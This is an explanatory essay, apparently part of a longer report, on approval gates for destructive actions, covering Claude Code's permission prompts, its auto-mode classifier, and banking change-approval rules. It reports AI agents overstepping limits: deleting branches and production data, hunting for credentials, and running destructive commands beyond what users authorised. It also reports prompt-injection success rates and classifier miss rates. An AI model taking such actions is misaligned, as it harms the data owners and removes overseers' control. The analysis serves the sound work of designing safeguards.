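Atlassian immediately blocked bulk deletion of sites. It promised to make every deletion of customer data a soft delete, to test restoration before deleting anything, and to start each new kind of deletion on its own sites before gradually extending it to customers' sites. Starting with its own sites could have helped in April, because about 180 of the 883 sites belonged to Atlassian, by its early count.

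By August, Atlassian (2022) had reduced the number of services that could delete sites, set up a way to recover customers' contact details, and started building delayed deletion. In November, Atlassian (2022) described a forthcoming feature that would suspend a site for 14 days before deleting it and let the customer's administrators ask for it back during that time. Atlassian had planned to simulate a deletion on the scale of April's before the end of the year, but by November its teams had only talked through such scenarios, and the company had moved the technical exercise to the next quarter.

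These changes make a wrong deletion easier to undo. Atlassian's published plans don't include making the API reject a site's ID when the caller means to delete an app. That check would have stopped the April script at the first wrong ID.

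## Claude Code: how people and classifiers answer permission requests

Atlassian's reviewers missed the mistake in a single script, while a developer who works with a coding agent may have to judge hundreds of commands in a day. Anthropic has published figures on how people handle permission requests in Claude Code, the agent Grigorev was using when he lost his course platform. Since August 2026, a second AI model has answered most of these requests by default.

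### Which controls run outside the model

A language model can only request an action, such as running `npm test`. Claude Code, an ordinary program on the developer's computer, carries out the request or blocks it. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, in Manual mode the program prompts the user for permission before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or use the network. The user can allow the action, refuse it, or allow it and turn off future prompts for such commands. Because the user normally gave the agent its task, their answer is a confirmation rather than an approval.

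A company can also decide in advance by writing rules. This one blocks `terraform destroy`:

```
{ "permissions": { "deny": ["Bash(terraform destroy *)"] } }
```

Permission rules can deny a command, allow it, or make Claude Code ask for permission. Claude Code checks the deny rules first, so an allow rule can't override them. Anthropic stresses that Claude Code, not the model, enforces these rules. Instructions in a prompt or in `CLAUDE.md`, a project's file of standing instructions, only influence what the model generates, as Lemkin's freeze instruction did at Replit.

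A rule of this kind matches the text of a command, so it may miss the same command written differently. Anthropic therefore doesn't regard such a rule as a security boundary. A sandbox gives stronger protection because the operating system restricts which files and network addresses a command can reach, however the agent wrote it.

Hooks are scripts that Claude Code runs at fixed points, including just before an action. According to Anthropic's *Hooks guide*, a hook can allow the action, block it or prompt the user to decide. A block applies in every permission mode, including the one that skips all prompts, but an installed extension can override it on some machines without managed settings. Some hooks use a Claude model instead of a fixed script to make the decision, so a company should check which kind it has.

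In an example from Anthropic, an insurer's agent releases new versions of a customer portal. The hook allows releases to the development environment and prompts the person running the session to approve releases to staging. For production, it looks up a change ticket and blocks the release unless the release manager has approved that ticket for that exact version. This satisfies the second and third conditions for a gate, provided the agent can't write to the ticket records.

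The hook doesn't satisfy the first requirement because it runs on the developer's machine, where the developer may be able to influence its answer. Anthropic recommends that the production server check the ticket too. With that check in place, the hook mostly saves time because the agent learns early how to get approval.

If the hook's script crashes, Claude Code normally lets the action proceed. A company that uses the hook to gate deletions therefore needs to set it to block on failure.

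### Settings that users cannot switch off

A developer can usually turn off a hook stored in the project. To prevent this, an administrator can put the hook in managed settings, which take precedence over user and project settings. Managed settings can also disable the mode that skips permission prompts and make Claude Code ignore permission rules and hooks from most other sources.

| Control | What decides | Who can remove it |
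|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | The agent's own model | Anyone who can edit them |
| Permission prompt | The user | The user, by changing mode |
| Deny rule or scripted hook in the project | A fixed rule, outside the model | The developer |
| The same rule or hook in managed settings | A fixed rule, outside the model | An administrator of the machine |
| Auto mode | A second model, separate from the agent's | The user, by changing mode |

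Many developers are administrators of their own computers, and Anthropic's *Managed settings* notes that they can edit the managed file. It suggests redeploying the file on a schedule. It also says the settings apply only to Claude Code, so they don't cover another company's agent. Managed settings are a good way to keep a policy consistent across a company, but they don't replace the check on the production server.

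### What a 97 per cent approval rate shows

Users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 per cent. Anthropic takes the 97 per cent rate as a sign that many people click without reading.

A high approval rate doesn't show that people approve requests without reading them, though they may well do so. Suppose Ines gets 200 requests in a day and one of them would do damage. She approves 99.5 per cent if she judges every request perfectly, and 100 per cent if she approves them all without reading. Nobody can tell from the rate whether she was careful without knowing how many requests were harmful. The same caution applies to the approval rates of change boards.

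Anthropic contrasts the permission prompts with plans, the lists of proposed steps that Claude can present before it starts work. Users reject 39 per cent of plans. They probably read plans more closely than prompts, but rejecting a plan is also the usual way to ask for a different one, so some of the rejections must come from people changing their minds about a design.

Users' settings are better evidence that people want the prompts to stop. By Anthropic's figures, 62 per cent of users had either skipped permission prompts altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. As of June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule to allow some shell commands. Many of those rules allowed any Python or Node program, which in effect allows almost anything.

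People also give the agent more freedom as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that new users let the agent run without prompts in about 20 per cent of sessions. jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy Anthropic*, a summary of the same study, reports that this share passes 40 per cent by about 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, the rate at which users interrupt the agent rises from 5 to about 9 per cent. Experienced users seem to stop approving each step and instead watch for problems.

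Growing trust is only one possible explanation. Manual approval was the default at the time, and *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), as reproduced in The Greek Courier, acknowledges that some users may just have been configuring the product to suit themselves. The people who reach 750 sessions are also not representative of those who start, since someone who had a bad accident in session 30 may have left.

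### Approval fatigue in a controlled test

The best evidence on approval fatigue with coding agents comes from a study Anthropic paid for. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. In each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer, without running the command. The vendor then compared the testers' answers with the decisions of auto mode, in which a classifier model, rather than the user, decides whether to allow or block each action.

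Anthropic gives the totals and the number of commands that only one side caught. The rest of the table follows by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89 per cent. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 of these commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone, so a person clicking through prompts adds almost nothing to the classifier.

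Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The drop is consistent with fatigue, though the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the fastest clickers from the start. The number of prompts within a session can't explain most of the failures, because testers failed to refuse about five in six dangerous commands even early on.

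The study's participants had nothing of their own to protect, which probably made them less careful than a developer with a live database, but they also knew that someone was evaluating them. Anthropic, which sells auto mode, gives no matching figure for harmless commands in this study. That figure matters because a classifier that blocked everything would score 100 per cent on harmful ones. I would be surprised if better conditions closed the whole gap between people and the classifier, but I wouldn't treat 13.6 per cent as the catch rate of a colleague who reviews four deletions a day.

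Smaller studies have similar findings. Of the 16 participants in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that user review was a factor in 105 of its 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of those, the user had turned the prompts off. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or deadline pressure instead of trust. A tool that learns from past approvals could therefore wrongly treat them as signs of trust.

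Studies of better prompts haven't established how long the improvement lasts. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, each of the 80 reviewers made 12 decisions, too few to show whether the improvement would remain by the hundredth decision.

### What the classifier receives

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its paid plans. Later versions extend this to interactive sessions on every plan. Claude Code still applies deny rules and explicit "ask" rules first. It then allows most read-only actions and edits inside the project, because the user can review those edits afterwards, and sends nearly everything else to the classifier.

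The classifier works in two stages. A fast check answers yes or no and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, a slower check reasons about the same material and makes the final decision. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages, the project's `CLAUDE.md` and the agent's actions, apart from simple lookups. It leaves out the agent's prose so that the agent can't argue for a bad command, and the results of commands so that hostile text in a web page or file can't reach the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, including both the prose and the results made the classifier worse at catching unauthorised actions. When Anthropic also removed the user's messages, the classifier caught more of these actions but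 blocked things users had plainly asked for.

This design has a drawback that Atlassian's engineers would recognise. If the agent deletes item `7f3a91c2`, the classifier has the ID but not the lookup result that would identify the item as a storefront. Claude Code makes a few exceptions, such as giving the classifier the state of a repository before a command that could discard unsaved work. A company can also write a hook that attaches trusted facts to an earlier result, and each item's type would be useful to include.

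### How often the classifier is wrong

| Test | Sample | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Real commands from Anthropic's staff | 10,000 | Blocked 0.4% of harmless ones |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | Missed 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | Missed 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands in the tester study | 1,053 | Missed 11% |
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | Not given | Missed 7%, down from 12% |

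The first three results come from the earlier post, published when the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It now uses Sonnet 5 by default. The last two results date from August 2026.

The 17 per cent miss rate is the most relevant to accidents, because those 52 actions came from real sessions. It is also the least precise, because with only about nine misses the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something the user had said as consent. A request to "clean up the PR", for example, doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite the project's history.

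Retries could make this worse. If an agent attempted the same deletion three times, and the classifier had an independent 17 per cent chance of missing each attempt, at least one would get through 43 per cent of the time. This estimate is pessimistic because Anthropic instructs the agent not to work around a block, and the classifier would probably judge similar attempts similarly. But "blocked" in these tests means only that one attempt failed, so the data could still be deleted later in the session.

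Other work suggests that ambiguity is a general problem. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which automated permission systems missed some overreaching actions when the prompts were deliberately ambiguous.

### The classifier looks for the requester's consent

Auto mode blocks many of the actions that caused the losses at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club. The actions it blocks by default include searching for usable credentials, deleting stored data that the agent didn't create and the user didn't name, and running `terraform destroy`. Under auto mode, the two cases would probably have ended differently from each other.

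Crane never asked for a deletion, so the PocketOS agent had no consent for one. A classifier of this kind would have had a good chance of stopping the agent when it searched for a token or when it tried to delete the volume.

Grigorev, however, had agreed to `terraform destroy`. The classifier might have blocked the command at first, because it wouldn't have received the agent's proposal and a bare "yes" doesn't identify the command. In auto mode, a user can override most blocks by naming the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous. Grigorev believed that only duplicates were at risk, so he would quite possibly have named the command and told the agent to go ahead.

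That is reasonable for a personal tool, but it makes the user's message a confirmation, not an approval.

Instructions like Lemkin's freeze have some effect in auto mode. If a user writes "don't deploy until I've reviewed it", the classifier treats this as a reason to block deployments until the user lifts the restriction. But Claude Code doesn't store the instruction as a rule, and it can disappear when the program shortens a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any restriction that must always apply.

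Companies can also choose between adding prohibitions to the classifier's instructions and setting deny rules in managed settings. A developer's personal exception can override some of the prohibitions in the instructions, and Anthropic's *Auto mode config* says the combination of company and developer rules isn't "a hard policy boundary". A deny rule in managed settings takes effect before the classifier, so these exceptions can't override it.

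### Measured destructive behaviour

Anthropic calls the usual fault "overeager" behaviour, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. It documented this in the system card (safety report) for Claude Opus 4.6. Its internal log includes an agent that deleted remote branches after misreading an instruction, and another that tried to change the structure of a production database. More recently, auto mode stopped an agent from killing processes across about two thousand pods (groups of containers) and from making deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs.

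Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was as serious as damage to production. The share was 2.4 per cent for flagged sessions in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

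Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare its models with OpenAI's on prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or file are meant to redirect the agent towards harmful and irreversible actions. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03 per cent of attempts succeeded when the model had full access and 5.83 per cent when it ran with OpenAI's automatic reviewer. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's three latest models in auto mode. OpenAI has since updated its reviewer.

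Even without auto mode, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09 per cent of the time on average, so most of the protection in that test came from the agent's model rather than the classifier. If models keep improving at this rate, it is reasonable to ask whether a gate is still necessary.

Companies run agents so often that even rare failures can recur. If an agent takes an unwanted destructive action in one session out of 20,000, a company running 1,000 sessions a day can expect one such action every 20 days. A model ten times as reliable would lengthen the interval to 200 days, but running ten times as many sessions would bring it back to 20. A better model also wouldn't solve Grigorev's problem, because an agent that follows instructions perfectly will carry out mistaken ones.

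### Where 67 minutes could go

Suppose Ines's agent makes 200 requests a day, four of them destructive, and she spends 20 seconds on each. She would spend about 67 minutes a day on requests, including 80 seconds on the four destructive ones.

The shop could instead let the other 196 run inside a sandbox with no access to production, and send the four deletions to Priya. If she spends ten minutes on each, reviewing them takes 40 minutes a day. That saves the shop 27 minutes a day and gives each deletion 30 times as much review time. Priya could spend nearly 17 minutes on each before the new arrangement took longer than the old one.

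However, Priya spends those 40 minutes, not Ines. With ten developers like Ines, reviewing deletions would take 400 minutes, most of one person's working day. The shop would need several approvers, or fewer deletions that require approval. Soft delete could exempt some of them, since a deletion that staff can undo a week later doesn't need ten minutes of study beforehand.

The rule must also sort requests correctly. If it recognises only three of the four deletions, nobody sees the fourth. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated reviewers who became more likely to approve with each prompt and found that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones are those that matter. The fatigue was an assumption, and changing it changed which policy did best. In another test, an agent could split a payment into small amounts that needed no approval. A limit on the total stopped this completely, and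 a daily limit on deleted records would do the same for Priya.

### Approving each action or reviewing afterwards

Approving every action lets the user stop damage before it happens, which a later review can't do. The user may also know something that no rule contains, such as that a folder called "old" holds the only copy of last year's accounts. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed within their permitted workspace but did more than the user had asked, which a sandbox wouldn't prevent.

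The alternative is to limit what the agent can reach and review its work when it finishes. The limits don't depend on a person staying alert, and the reviewer can read one set of changes instead of interrupting other work 200 times. Anthropic says teams and enterprises using auto mode complete about 25 per cent more pull requests, though the early adopters may already have been busier teams. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that a sandbox protects people only if they configure it correctly.

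Limits and later review are clearly the better choice for code in a repository, because a reviewer can reject a bad edit without losing anything, which isn't true of a deletion in production.

People do seem to engage with plans, but a plan in Claude Code is a description that the agent can depart from, unlike a saved Terraform plan. One of the options for accepting a plan also switches the session to auto mode. If Ines approved "remove the unused tables" with that option, the agent and the classifier would decide which tables to remove.

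Anthropic calls auto mode's 17 per cent miss rate arguably a step backwards for anyone who already reviews every action carefully, and it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. If Ines requested a deletion, Priya should have to review it before the database accepts the command.

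## Financial regulators: what approval records show and what the rules require

Banks and insurers had a second person approve changes to their computer systems long before they had AI agents. For risky changes, many also use a change advisory board, a committee that authorises and schedules them. In 2020 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, asked 23 firms for their records of these approvals. The records show how often boards approved changes and how often changes went wrong, but much less about what the boards prevented.

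### What the FCA counted

The figures in the FCA's *Implementing Technology Change* cover the changes that a sample of eight wholesale firms, eight retail firms and seven insurers made to production in 2019. The FCA published the results on 5 February 2021, according to Fintech and Digital Assets' *Implementing Technology Change Successes and Pitfalls in Financial Services* (2021).

| Type of change | Number | Share that led to an incident |
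|---|---|---|
| All changes | Over 1 million | 1.6% |
| Major changes, which the firm considers high-risk or high-impact | Nearly 68,000 | 3.8% |
| Emergency changes, which go through a faster process | Over 33,000 | 1.5% |

The totals are not fully consistent. The main text gives 13,767 incidents caused by changes, while an annex gives nearly 20,000. At a rate of 1.6 per cent, 13,767 incidents imply about 860,000 changes, not a million. The FCA requested full logs from four additional firms, which may explain the difference, but the rates are best treated as approximate.

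Change boards approved more than 90 per cent of the major changes they reviewed, and in some firms the board rejected no changes all year. The FCA questioned whether these boards provide much assurance, and suggested that many act more like "flight control", coordinating changes instead of checking them.

A high approval rate is weak evidence of careless review, as with Claude Code's permission prompts, but the FCA also knew how the changes turned out. If a board approved all 1,000 of a firm's major changes and they failed at the average rate, about 38 would cause an incident. The members may have read every request carefully and still missed those faults, because a request may not reveal the fault, as happened at Atlassian.

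A board can also prevent failures without rejecting anything. Before the meeting, an engineer who expects hard questions may write a better plan for undoing the change. If the board sends a request back for more testing and approves it a week later, the log may record only the approval.

### Why the most closely reviewed changes fail most often

Major changes were more than twice as likely as other changes to cause an incident, although firms generally gave them more scrutiny. Firms send changes to a board because they expect them to be risky, so those changes would probably fail more often with or without the board's review, and their higher incident rate doesn't mean the scrutiny was useless.

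Suppose a bank makes 10,000 routine changes, of which 1.5 per cent fail, and 1,000 major ones, of which 6 per cent would fail without review. The board catches a third of the bad major changes, preventing 20 of the 60 failures. The major changes still fail at 4 per cent, well over twice the routine rate. The FCA's figures are consistent with this example, but they would also be consistent with a bank whose board prevented no failures.

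The FCA also looked for practices that went with fewer or milder incidents. It scored each firm on the number of incidents per change, their severity, their duration and whether customers noticed. It then grouped firms with similar scores and looked for traits they shared. The better performers tended to have:

- governance arrangements that had been in place for more than a year
- less legacy technology, meaning old systems still in use although replacements exist
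- a large share of the IT budget devoted to change
- smaller and more frequent releases
- risk management as part of daily project work.

Each of these practices may help, but the associations have other plausible explanations. Firms told the FCA that they reviewed their governance on several occasions, including after failures. A firm with many incidents may therefore replace its arrangements more often than a firm with few, in which case the incidents would be a cause of newer arrangements rather than a result of them.

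Splitting releases into smaller ones also lowers a firm's incidents per change, even if it makes them no safer, because it increases the number of changes. If a firm splits one large release into ten small ones and the same fault gets through, it still has one incident, but its incidents per change fall by 90 per cent. Small releases are probably safer as well, since a fault in one is easier to find and undo.

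The sample is also small for a search across so many practices. Firms that described more of their work as DevOps, an approach that brings developers and operations staff closer together, had a slightly higher failure rate. The FCA drew no firm conclusion about DevOps because of the sample size, and the same caution seems right for the practices it viewed favorably.

The review doesn't compare firms that had boards with firms that had none. A bank could learn more from its own records by introducing a gate in randomly chosen teams first and comparing their incidents with those of the teams still waiting. It could also plant harmless but clearly faulty requests and count how many the approvers catch, much as Anthropic's vendor did with its testers.

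### External approval in the DevOps surveys

DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), a research programme now part of Google Cloud, has studied approval by surveying people who work in software. It is unrelated to the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which is also abbreviated as DORA.

DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* used survey answers from almost 1,000 people. DORA recruited them through mailing lists and social media and asked them to pass the survey on (snowball sampling). Respondents reported how often they released software, how long a change took to reach production, how quickly they recovered from failures, and what share of changes failed. DORA used these answers to sort them into elite, high, medium and low performers.

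Respondents were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers if significant changes needed formal outside approval, such as from a change board or a senior manager. They were 1.8 times as likely to be elite performers if they had a clear approval process, meaning they knew the steps and expected to get through them promptly.

The first ratio can make the difference seem larger than it is, because only 12 per cent of all respondents were low performers. If half the respondents had needed external approval, about 17 per cent of them would have been low performers, compared with 7 per cent of the rest. Most people who needed external approval would have been in the other three groups.

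| | FCA review | DORA survey |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Firms' change and incident figures for 2019 | Individuals' answers at one point in time |
| Sample | 23 financial firms | Almost 1,000 people, 12% of them in financial services |
| Good performance | Few, short and mild incidents | Frequent releases, quick delivery, quick recovery and few failures |
| Main finding on external approval | Boards approved over 90% of major changes | It was associated with low performance |
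| Typical failure rate | 1.6% of changes | 46–60% for low performers, 0–15% for all other groups |

Two of DORA's four measures concern speed, and waiting for a board takes time. A team with a board may therefore score worse even if the board prevents serious accidents. The more relevant finding is that DORA found no evidence that formal approval went with a lower failure rate. (One sentence in the report seems to contradict this by describing earlier research in which heavy approval was "negatively correlated" with failures. The next paragraph cites the same research for the opposite point, so the sentence is probably a slip.)

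The lack of evidence for a benefit doesn't show that there is none, especially when failure rates are grouped into such broad ranges. The FCA's rates for all changes and for major changes both fall within DORA's lowest range. A bank whose board halved the failure rate of major changes from 3.8 to 1.9 per cent would stay in that range. The survey also measures how many changes fail but not how severe the failures are, so deleting a customer database counts the same as breaking a web page that an engineer restores in ten minutes.

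DORA's explanation is that extra approvals slow releases, so teams release changes in larger, riskier batches, and it reports that its data supported this. But companies also add approvals after failures, so poor performance may be the reason a company has an approval board. A survey that asks everyone once can't show which came first, and DORA's statistical model is based on correlations. DORA checked whether industry and company size affected its results, but those checks don't settle the order.

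None of this justifies letting people approve their own work, and DORA agrees that no individual should control a change from start to finish. Its *Streamlining change approval* recommends approval by a colleague during development, supported by automated tests, with extra scrutiny for high-risk changes. It warns that people far removed from a change may not understand its implications. Amazon's two-person review is closer to this model than to a change board, provided the reviewers know the system.

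DORA's 2019 report also accepts pair programming, in which two people write the code together, as a form of review. Pairing works less well as an approval gate because both people are in effect requesters. A team would also need a separate approval to deploy a deletion.

### Slack's board met nine times a week

Slack, the workplace messaging company, had three serious incidents in October 2020. One lasted four hours, another lasted 39 hours, and the third degraded service for all users for about 13 hours. In response, Slack set up a change board for its infrastructure, which a senior Slack engineer describes in the talk *Thawing the Great Code Slush* (Lemaire, 2024). The board met nine times a week, every morning and afternoon except Friday afternoon. Engineers submitted changes in a Slack channel, then had to monitor each approved change by hand and post updates.

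In the month before the restrictions, 170 people opened 2,473 pull requests in the main repository for server settings. At that pace, the board would have had about 63 to consider at each meeting, which leaves less than a minute for each if the meeting lasts an hour. Engineers may well have submitted fewer changes once they had to go through the board, but that would have delayed some useful repairs too.

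Lemaire does not report how many hours the board took or how many incidents it prevented. If ten people had attended nine half-hour meetings a week, the meetings would have taken 45 person-hours, more than one engineer's working week. Engineers also spent time preparing requests and waiting for answers.

Lemaire asked whether the board was essentially "really good code review", and began training other engineers to do the board's job. They learned to ask how many systems a change could affect, how faithfully the author had tested it, what the author would watch during the release, and how to undo it. Engineers took a quiz before becoming deputies. Slack wanted at least two deputies on every team, in different regions so that reviews didn't have to wait until the next morning.

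The training started in mid-April 2021. Within a month it had added more than 20 approvers and tripled the total, which implies that Slack started with about ten. By the time of the talk in 2024, Slack had 220 approvers. The same repository received 2,508 pull requests between February and March 2024, or about 11 per approver.

Slack kept review by a second person but removed most of the wait for it. It also improved its testing and made its releases more gradual during the same period, so even a fall in outages wouldn't have shown which change was responsible. A company that copies this arrangement might still want to let fewer people approve deletions, since 220 people are unlikely to know equally well what data other systems depend on.

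### AI use and unstable releases

DORA's later surveys suggest that AI increases the amount of work sent for review. Encore, which sells development tools, quotes DORA's 2024 estimates in *State of AI Native Delivery 2026* (2026). Each 25 per cent rise in AI adoption was associated with a 1.5 per cent fall in throughput, the pace at which teams deliver changes, and a 7.2 per cent fall in stability.

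Nearly 5,000 people answered the next survey between 13 June and 21 July 2025, according to a Chinese site's copy of the summary, *2025年AI辅助软件开发状况报告* (DORA, 2025). This time AI use was associated with higher throughput, but it was still associated with lower stability. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, summarises the result as more throughput, often with less stability.

Google Cloud (2025) attributes this to faster coding exposing weaknesses later in the process. Without good automated tests, version control and quick feedback, a larger volume of changes leads to instability. Harvey told TechTarget (2025) that he wasn't surprised speed improved first, since there is always pressure to move faster.

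The explanation is plausible, but it also rests on correlations in survey data. Ninety per cent of respondents used AI by 2025, so the result depends mostly on differences in how much they used it. "AI use" can mean anything from accepting a suggested line of code to letting an agent deploy software. The finding gives good reason to expect more faulty changes to reach the approval gate, but it doesn't show that adding approvals would restore stability.

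In June 2026, Google published findings from a DORA report on companies' returns from AI in software development. @IT's Japanese article on the findings, *「生成AIは失敗だった？」* (2026), reports that testing and change approval become bottlenecks when individual developers produce code much faster. DORA advises companies to expand both stages in advance. For approval, that could mean training more reviewers, as Slack did, or exempting easily reversed changes from review.

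### What Cyera's incident count supports

*Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), from Cyera, which sells data-security products, starts with 7,246 public reports of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026. Halamish and Tokarev used a series of Claude prompts, then manual review, to pick out 344 cases relevant to businesses. In 188 of these, an AI system harmed a company's production systems without any attacker. The largest group was 65 cases in which an agent deleted data or destroyed code.

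Halamish and Tokarev recommend five controls: approval for irreversible actions, no more access than the agent's user has, checks at the moment of action, limits on spending and request rates, and a log of every action. They claim that these controls together would have prevented most of the 344 cases. For approval alone, they claim only that it covers most of the 65 deletions, so saying that mandatory confirmation would have prevented most of the incidents overstates Cyera's claim. Stopping all 65 deletions would have prevented only 19 per cent of the cases, although approval might also have stopped some unwanted payments and outages.

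The claim is counterfactual, but Halamish and Tokarev don't publish a case-by-case assessment of what each control would have done. They point out that almost all the deletions happened without a confirmation step. If most agents with such access ran without one, that would be true whether or not confirmation helps. To estimate the benefit, Cyera would need to know how many sessions had a confirmation step and how many of those still ended in a deletion.

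They also use "confirmation" and "approval" almost interchangeably, though the two could produce very different results. If users had refused dangerous commands as rarely as Anthropic's testers did, confirmation prompts would have stopped about nine of the 65 deletions. Grigorev, for example, had already agreed to the command that deleted his course platform. An independent approver who could see what the command would delete might have stopped most of the deletions.

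The counts call for some caution. The three main categories add up to 218 cases, not 188, perhaps because some cases belong to more than one. The text lists 65 deletions and 19 cases of financial harm, while a chart in the same article shows 69 and 10. A longer version by Halamish and Tokarev says that PocketOS permanently lost some recent data, although Crane had announced a month earlier that Railway had recovered the database. That error suggests they didn't check every case against later reports.

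Cyera also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, since it sells security controls for company data. The recommendation to require approval for irreversible actions is still sensible. Individual cases with a known sequence of events, such as PocketOS, support it better because a reader can work out which control would have blocked the command.

### Who may approve under EU rules

The EU limits whom financial firms can choose to approve changes. The Digital Operational Resilience Act sets rules for their computer systems, and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024) adds the details. Article 17 of the regulation covers all changes to software, hardware, systems and security settings, and requires firms to have "mechanisms to ensure the independence" of the functions that approve changes from those that request and implement them. The European Commission says it requires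 this separation to prevent conflicts of interest and to have each change judged objectively.

This is stricter than the gate formula in one respect. The formula excludes only requesters, while Article 17 also separates approval from implementation. If $I_c$ is the set of people or agents who carry out the change, the eligible approvers are

$$A_e \setminus (R_c \cup I_c)$$

Suppose Ines requests a deletion at a bank, and Tomas approves it and then runs the script by hand. His approval satisfies the original formula but not Article 17, because he both approved and implemented the change. The bank could avoid this by having its deployment system run the script after approval, as GitHub does.

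The word "functions" leaves some doubt about whether peer review within a team is enough. On a strict reading, engineers who build and deploy a service belong to one function, so someone from another function has to approve their changes. On a looser reading, the roles only have to be separate for each change, which is the dynamic separation that Nash and Poland preferred. Under the regulation, requirements should be proportionate to a firm's size and complexity, which gives the looser reading some support. A bank that relies on approval within a team should probably ask its supervisor which reading applies before an incident occurs.

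As well as independent approvers, Article 17 requires firms to document a change's purpose, scope and expected outcome, and to plan how to abort or reverse it. It doesn't require approvals to cover an exact version of the change, or platforms to block changes that lack such an approval. A bank could plausibly meet the text of Article 17 with independent approvers and a ticket system, yet still let an engineer edit the script after approval.

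Article 21, on access, fills part of that gap. Firms must separate duties so that nobody holds a combination of access rights that could be used to get around controls, such as being able to both request a deletion and edit the list of approvers. The same article limits shared accounts and requires firms to be able to identify who performed each action, while Article 20 requires them to identify both people and systems uniquely. An agent working in Tomas's logged-in session would make these identification requirements hard to meet, because the log would show its actions as his.

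The rules require firms to have adequate safeguards for emergency changes, and procedures to document, assess and approve them after implementation. Approval after implementation suits only repairs that engineers can reverse. The FCA found that some UK firms classed almost 20 per cent of their changes as emergencies. At such a firm, a requester who can label a change an emergency can easily postpone its approval, so neither an agent nor the person instructing it should be able to apply that label alone.

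Some smaller firms follow a simplified regime, but they also need a change management procedure under Article 38 (reproduced in Advisera's *Commission Delegated Regulation that supports DORA regulation*).

### Dual authorization in NIST's catalogue

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats independence and enforcement as separate controls in SP 800-53, its catalogue written mainly for federal systems. Under separation of duties (AC-5), an organisation decides which duties must go to different people, then sets access permissions to match. The more specific dual authorization control, AC-3(2), requires the system to enforce approval by two authorised people before it carries out commands or actions the organisation has chosen.

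One of the two people can be the requester, so Ines and Tomas could authorise a deletion that Ines requested. This gives the same protection as requiring one approval from someone other than the requester. The control refers to individuals, so an agent's account shouldn't count as either of the two people.

Dual authorization is closer to an approval gate than Article 17 is, because the system has to enforce it, but it applies only where an organisation chooses to use it. NIST includes separation of duties in its standard sets of controls for moderate-impact and high-impact systems, but leaves dual authorization out of all its standard sets. An organisation that follows them exactly may therefore have separate roles but no technical block on a deletion.

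NIST also defines dual authorization for changes to system components an organisation selects, CM-5(4), and for deleting backups, CP-9(7). The backup control resembles the protection AWS and Azure offer for backup vaults. To require two people for deleting a live database, an organisation would have to add that deletion to its own list of actions that need dual authorization.
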